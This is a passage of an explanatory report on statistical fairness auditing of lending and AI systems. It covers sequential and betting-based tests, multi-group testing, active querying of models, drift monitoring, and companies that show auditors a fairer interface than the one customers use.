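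Splitting the data halves the sample available for testing, so it isn't always worthwhile. If the search narrows the list to two groups, each group's excess over the tolerance has to be about 4.0 full-data standard errors for the test to have 80% power. Testing all 26 original groups on the full data with a Bonferroni correction requires only 3.7. With 2,592 groups, testing them all requires 5.0, so splitting is better as long as the first half identifies the right groups. An auditor who finds a suspicious group after using all the records has no data left to test it on, and needs data on new applicants before calling the gap a violation.

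## Testing as the evidence arrives

The tests described so far assume that the auditor fixes a sample size, collects the sample and tests once. But a lender's decisions arrive a few at a time, and an auditor who queries a live system can check the result after every answer. Stopping early saves queries and shortens the time an unfair system stays in use. Ordinary tests don't allow this, because their error rates hold only if the results don't affect when the auditor stops.

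Suppose a lender approves both groups at exactly the same rate. The auditor tests for a gap of zero at the 5% level every month, on all the data so far, and stops at the first significant result. The observed gap drifts up and down as applicants arrive, and one bad month is enough for a false alarm. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often this happens in a trial of two equally good treatments, and the arithmetic is the same for two groups of applicants:

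| Number of looks | False alarm rate if every look uses the 5% level | Level per look that keeps the overall rate at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

With 1,000 looks the rate is 53%, and an auditor who never stops looking is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. (Ten independent tests would do worse than ten looks, with a rate of 40%. The looks share most of their data, so their results tend to agree.)

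The last column shows the classical remedy, which Pocock applied to a lymphoma trial with five planned looks. At the fifth look, 34% of patients had responded to one drug combination and 53% to the other, with a p-value of about 0.04. The difference was significant at the usual 5% level but not at the 1.6% level, so he called the result interesting but inconclusive. An auditor using this method has to choose the number of looks in advance, which is awkward when nobody knows how long the audit will last.

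### A likelihood ratio with two boundaries

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed an audit that checks the evidence after every query. The likelihood of a pair of approval rates is the probability they give to the decisions seen so far. The auditor finds the best-fitting pair with a gap above the tolerance, ε, and the best-fitting pair with a gap of at most ε, and compares them:

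Λ = ln(highest likelihood with a gap above ε / highest likelihood with a gap of at most ε)

Λ is positive when the observed gap exceeds the tolerance and negative when the gap is smaller. The auditor declares a violation if Λ reaches 2.77, accepts the system if Λ falls to −1.56, and otherwise sends another query. If Λ reaches neither threshold within 4,000 queries, or before the test records run out, the audit is inconclusive.

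The boundaries come from a sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. For a false alarm rate of 5% and a missed violation rate of 20%, they are ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77 and ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56. In large samples, the size of Λ is about half the square of the usual z statistic for the tolerance, so the audit stops when z rises above 2.35 or falls below −1.77. With approval rates near 57% and a 5-point tolerance, even a lender with an observed gap of zero needs about 600 applicants per group to reach the lower boundary and be accepted.

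Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested models that predict incomes from US census data, and compared men with women. They ran each audit 20 times at a 5-point tolerance, with the records in a different random order. These are the results when the auditor saw only the yes-or-no decisions:

| Criterion and data | True gap | Average queries | Violation | Accepted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
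| Statistical parity, Adult | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Statistical parity, California | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Equal opportunity, Adult | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity, California | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Equal opportunity, California (second model) | 0.9 points | 1,257 | 10% | 90% | 0% |

Large violations take relatively few queries to find. A fixed sample with 80% power to detect the 9.2-point gap would take up to about 3,500 queries, so early stopping used roughly a third fewer on average, though it detected the gap slightly less often.

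The 7.5-point gap shows a weakness of the method. Only 3,362 records counted towards equal opportunity, and the inconclusive runs used all of them. The average of 2,751 queries therefore implies that the four runs that found the violation stopped after only about 300. To cross the boundary that early, the observed gap probably had to be at least twice the true one. So the auditor reached the right verdict in those runs because an early sample overstated the gap by chance, which is also how false alarms arise.

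Two of the 20 runs with the 0.9-point gap ended in such a false alarm. Twenty runs are too few to estimate the false alarm rate, but there is reason to expect it to exceed 5%. Wald's boundaries work when both hypotheses specify the approval rates in advance. Here the auditor picks the best-fitting violation after seeing the data, which makes the evidence for a violation look stronger than it is. Pitsiorlas and colleagues claim no exact error guarantee and call the boundaries operational.

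They also compared the sequential audit with a fixed test that used every available query and was right in at least 95% of runs. The comparison is circular for equal opportunity on the Adult data, because the fixed test used the same 3,362 records that define the true gap.

### What scores and logits add

Some systems also reveal a score between 0 and 1, or the logit, the unbounded number that the model converts into the score. For the 9.2-point gap in statistical parity, the average number of queries fell from 2,349 with decisions alone to 2,157 with scores and 708 with logits. For the 17.2-point gap, it fell from 191 to 94 with scores and 77 with logits.

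The results for equal opportunity were less consistent. Using scores cut the number of queries needed to accept the model with a 2-point gap from 2,711 to 1,060, but with logits the audit was usually inconclusive. Neither scores nor logits helped much with the 7.5-point gap.

These audits also compare average scores or average logits instead of approval rates, with a separate tolerance for each. A 5-point gap in approval rates doesn't correspond to any one gap in logits, and a lender could have equal average logits in both groups and still approve them at different rates. An audit can therefore finish sooner because the gap in scores or logits is further from its tolerance, rather than because the auditor has learned more about approvals.

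### Testing by betting

To get a guarantee that holds whenever the auditor stops, the auditor has to commit to a guess before seeing each result. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, do this with an imaginary bettor who thinks the lender is unfair. She starts with a wealth of 1. Each round brings one decision from each group, with approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0, and her wealth changes as follows:

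new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B))

The stake, λ, is the share of her wealth that she bets on group A doing better, and a negative stake backs group B. She must choose it before she sees the two decisions. With a stake of 0.2, five rounds might go like this:

| Round | Group A | Group B | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approved | refused | 1.2 | 1.20 |
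| 2 | approved | approved | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | refused | approved | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 4 | approved | refused | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | approved | refused | 1.2 | 1.38 |

If the approval rates are equal, gains and losses are equally likely and no stake can make money on average. The auditor declares a violation when her wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. If she stopped at 20 and reached it with a fair lender more than one time in 20, her average final wealth would be above 1, her starting wealth, which is impossible in a fair game. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, however often she checks the data and whatever her reason for stopping.

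If the rates differ, her wealth tends to grow, provided the stake is sensible. For a lender that approves 60% of group A and 54% of group B, the best stake is about 0.12. With that stake, her wealth would take about 820 pairs on average to reach 20, close to the 840 applicants per group that a fixed one-sided test needs for 80% power. With a stake of 0.25, her wealth would slowly shrink toward zero even though the lender treats the groups differently. She can't know the best stake beforehand, so she needs extra rounds to learn it. Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake after each round based on earlier results and keep it between −0.5 and 0.5.

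If the data run out first, the method allows a regulator to declare a violation with probability wealth/20, so a final wealth of 5 would give a 25% chance. The 5% limit still holds, but the regulator would struggle to defend a verdict that depended on a random draw.

To test against a tolerance ε, the bettor plays two games, one for each direction of the gap, and must reach a wealth of 40 in either one to flag the lender. The multiplier in the first game is 1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B − ε), where λ is the stake. With a true gap of 6 points and a tolerance of 5, the test would need about 36,000 pairs even with the best stake. λ must be positive, although the paper's range includes negative values. With a negative stake, the bettor profits from a gap below the tolerance, so the test would eventually flag perfectly fair lenders.

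Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated permutation tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Without a correction, the repeated permutation tests had a false alarm rate far above the stated level, in some cases over 50%. Betting stayed within that level and nearly always found violations sooner than a corrected permutation test with the same false alarm rate. But the researchers chose a severe correction that halves the significance level at every look, so the tenth look uses about 0.005%, compared with 1.1% in Pocock's scheme for ten looks. Betting might have had a smaller advantage over Pocock's scheme, though an auditor can use that scheme only if the number of looks is known in advance.

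### Betting on many groups

Later work has extended the idea. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, mention tests from 2025 that bet on reports of harm from affected people and on changes in a language model's behaviour. Their own work covers many groups at once. A separate bettor plays against each group, and the auditor combines their wealth to test whether the system treats every group as intended. Here are four ways of doing so for ten groups at the 5% level:

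| Method | Wealth needed | Every bettor has 2 | One has 300, nine have 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest wealth (Bonferroni) | 200 | 2 | 300 |
| Average | 20 | 2 | 30.5 |
| Product | 20 | 1,024 | 0.6 |
| Half the average plus half the product | 20 | 513 | 15.5 |

The product detects a small problem that affects every group but misses a large problem in only one. The last method works well in both cases, though with a short delay when only one group is affected. In a simulation with 250 groups, the product still hadn't raised an alarm after 1,000 rounds when about 1% of groups had a problem. When 75% did, it typically raised one within 50 rounds.

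The product is valid only if the results for different groups are independent. If groups overlap, a single refusal can count twice, and the product can grow even when the system is fair. The average remains valid even when groups overlap. A large average or product shows that there is a problem in at least one group, but the auditor still has to find out which.

### Choosing what to ask

An auditor who can submit made-up applications can use each decision to choose the next application. Suppose the auditor knows that a lender approves everyone above some income but doesn't know the cut-off. Submitting an application from the middle of the remaining income range rules out half the possible cut-offs. Seven such queries locate the cut-off to within 1% of applicants, and an auditor who knows how incomes are distributed in each group can then calculate the gap in approval rates. Estimating that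 gap to within a percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 random queries.

Yan and Zhang (2022) developed this into a general method in *Active Fairness Auditing*. The auditor keeps track of every model consistent with the answers so far, asks the question that narrows the range of possible gaps most in the worst case, and stops when all the remaining models have nearly the same gap. The number of random queries needed grows with 1/e², where e is the acceptable error. For some linear models with d inputs, active methods need only about d × log(1/e) queries. Halving the error would therefore take four times as many random queries but only a fixed number of extra active ones.

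The reduction in queries depends on knowing what kind of model the company uses. Yan and Zhang's best method is too slow to compute in general, but they offer a practical approximation. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to language models, which have too many possible behaviours to track. They train two small stand-in models that both reproduce the answers so far, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest, and then query the cases on which the two disagree most.

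They estimated the gap between groups in AUC, a measure of ranking quality. For a hate speech detector, 144 queries brought the average error below 0.02, compared with 5,956 when they drew cases at random from each group. For GPT-4.1-mini, which matched biographies to professions, the figures were 340 and 1,748.

The first result probably overstates the benefit. Hartmann and colleagues built the detector, deliberately gave it a gap of about 0.14, and based it on the same type of network as the stand-ins. The GPT-4.1-mini result is more realistic, but the true gap there was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor could meet their looser target, an error of 0.05, by reporting a gap of zero without sending any queries. The interval between the two stand-ins isn't a confidence interval, because nothing guarantees that the real model lies between them.

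Testing by betting does have a guarantee when the auditor chooses cases along the way. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether accuracy falls below a required minimum for any group that makes up at least 5% of cases. The paper applies this test to a language model that extracts facts about housing, drug use and other social circumstances from clinical notes. The required minimum was 83%, and the model's accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories.

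Suppose the auditor bets that accuracy in some category is only 63%. Every wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.37/0.17, or 2.18, and every right answer multiplies it by 0.63/0.83, or 0.76. In the category with 58% accuracy, the wealth would reach 20 after about 18 cases on average. This is how Zhou and colleagues can sometimes reach a verdict with as few as 20 observations. But the 18-case figure assumes that the auditor goes straight to the worst category, and an auditor who searches badly may never find it. The procedure can also pass a system, but a pass means only that this auditor's search strategy didn't find a failing group. In the experiments, the less adaptive strategies often passed systems that had a failing group.

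### Systems that change

The betting test can be used even if a lender retrains its model every month and its applicants change. The null hypothesis is then that the gap is zero at every point in time. The test will eventually detect a gap that opens and stays open, but it may miss one that closes again. Chugg and colleagues tested this by replacing a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. The betting test took longer than usual to detect the unfairness, but its false alarm rate stayed within the set limit. The permutation test, which requires old and new decisions to have the same distribution, exceeded its limit even when corrected.

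The bettor can still lose money during a long fair period. If her wealth has dropped to 0.1 by the time the gap opens, it has to grow 200-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes about 1.8 times as long. She can instead divide her starting wealth among several games that begin at different times, as Zhou and colleagues do for an auditor who needs time to find a weak spot. If she divides it equally among 12 games, one starting each month, the game that starts when the gap opens has to grow its share 240-fold, however badly the earlier games went.

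Factory quality controllers have long used another method, the CUSUM chart, which adds up how far a measurement exceeds its normal level and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A betting test caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas a CUSUM chart eventually raises one, and the threshold determines how long that takes on average. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, used CUSUM charts to track the gap in error rates between groups of simulated patients with 16 diseases. False alarms and missed changes depended far more on which simulated set of patients they used than on the disease, so a threshold tuned on one set didn't work on another. If that holds for real patients, a hospital couldn't rely on a threshold tuned at another hospital.

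According to *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a survey of fairness monitoring, an auditor who assumes nothing about how the world changes can easily check whether a finite series of decisions was fair, but can't establish that decisions will be fair indefinitely. To draw conclusions about future decisions, the auditor has to assume that something will stay the same. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025), for instance, models the system as a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current state.

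### Companies that answer auditors differently

An auditor who queries a system may not see how it treats customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) points out that European rules lead platforms to set up special interfaces for audits. A company could connect a fair model to that interface and give customers a different one, and the auditor could not detect the switch by sending more queries to the interface. The paper cites researchers who found large discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections.

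One proposal is to compare the interface's answers with a second source that the company can't manipulate, such as what ordinary users see. In the experiment, gender was inferred from names with 94.2% accuracy, so even an honest company would show mismatches in about 5.8% of cases, or about 7 of 127 comparisons. More than 12 mismatches would be suspicious at the 5% level, and a company that altered a tenth of its answers would produce about 19. With 127 comparisons and 750 queries in total, the method detected manipulation 70% of the time.

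The auditor must measure the accuracy of the matching independently. If the company could persuade the auditor that the matching was only 85% accurate, the auditor would expect 19 mismatches even from an honest company.

Where there is no second source, an auditor may know the right answers for some cases. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) use such answers to detect companies that alter decisions to look fair, because the alterations usually lead to more mistakes. They proved that the auditor must keep this reference data secret. For example, to hide its 6-point gap, the lender from the start of the report would have to report 30 of its 230 refusals in group B as approvals. Of the 230 people refused, 72 would have repaid. If the lender knew the auditor's answers, it could pick 30 of those 72 and appear both fair and more accurate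 than it is.

If it picked 30 people at random without that knowledge, about 21 of them wouldn't repay. Its errors in group B would rise from 99 to about 110 out of 500, which an auditor could easily attribute to chance. Secret reference data therefore limits how large a gap a company can hide, but a gap of this size might still go undetected.

A company can also pass an audit honestly and then change its model. In Yan and Zhang's example, random queries cover half of a group, and the company then changes its decisions for the other half. This can move the gap by up to 50 points without contradicting any earlier answer. Yan and Zhang call an estimate manipulation-proof if every model consistent with the audit's answers has nearly the same gap. This guarantee covers only models of the type the auditor assumed, and achieving it can take more queries than an ordinary estimate.

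*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists two other defences: hiding the audit queries among many other queries, and requiring cryptographic proofs that a model is fair. It also notes that nearly all such work assumes the auditor is honest. When several auditors pool their results, a company could recruit one of them to submit false answers, and a cryptographic proof that the calculation was correct wouldn't reveal that the answers were made up.
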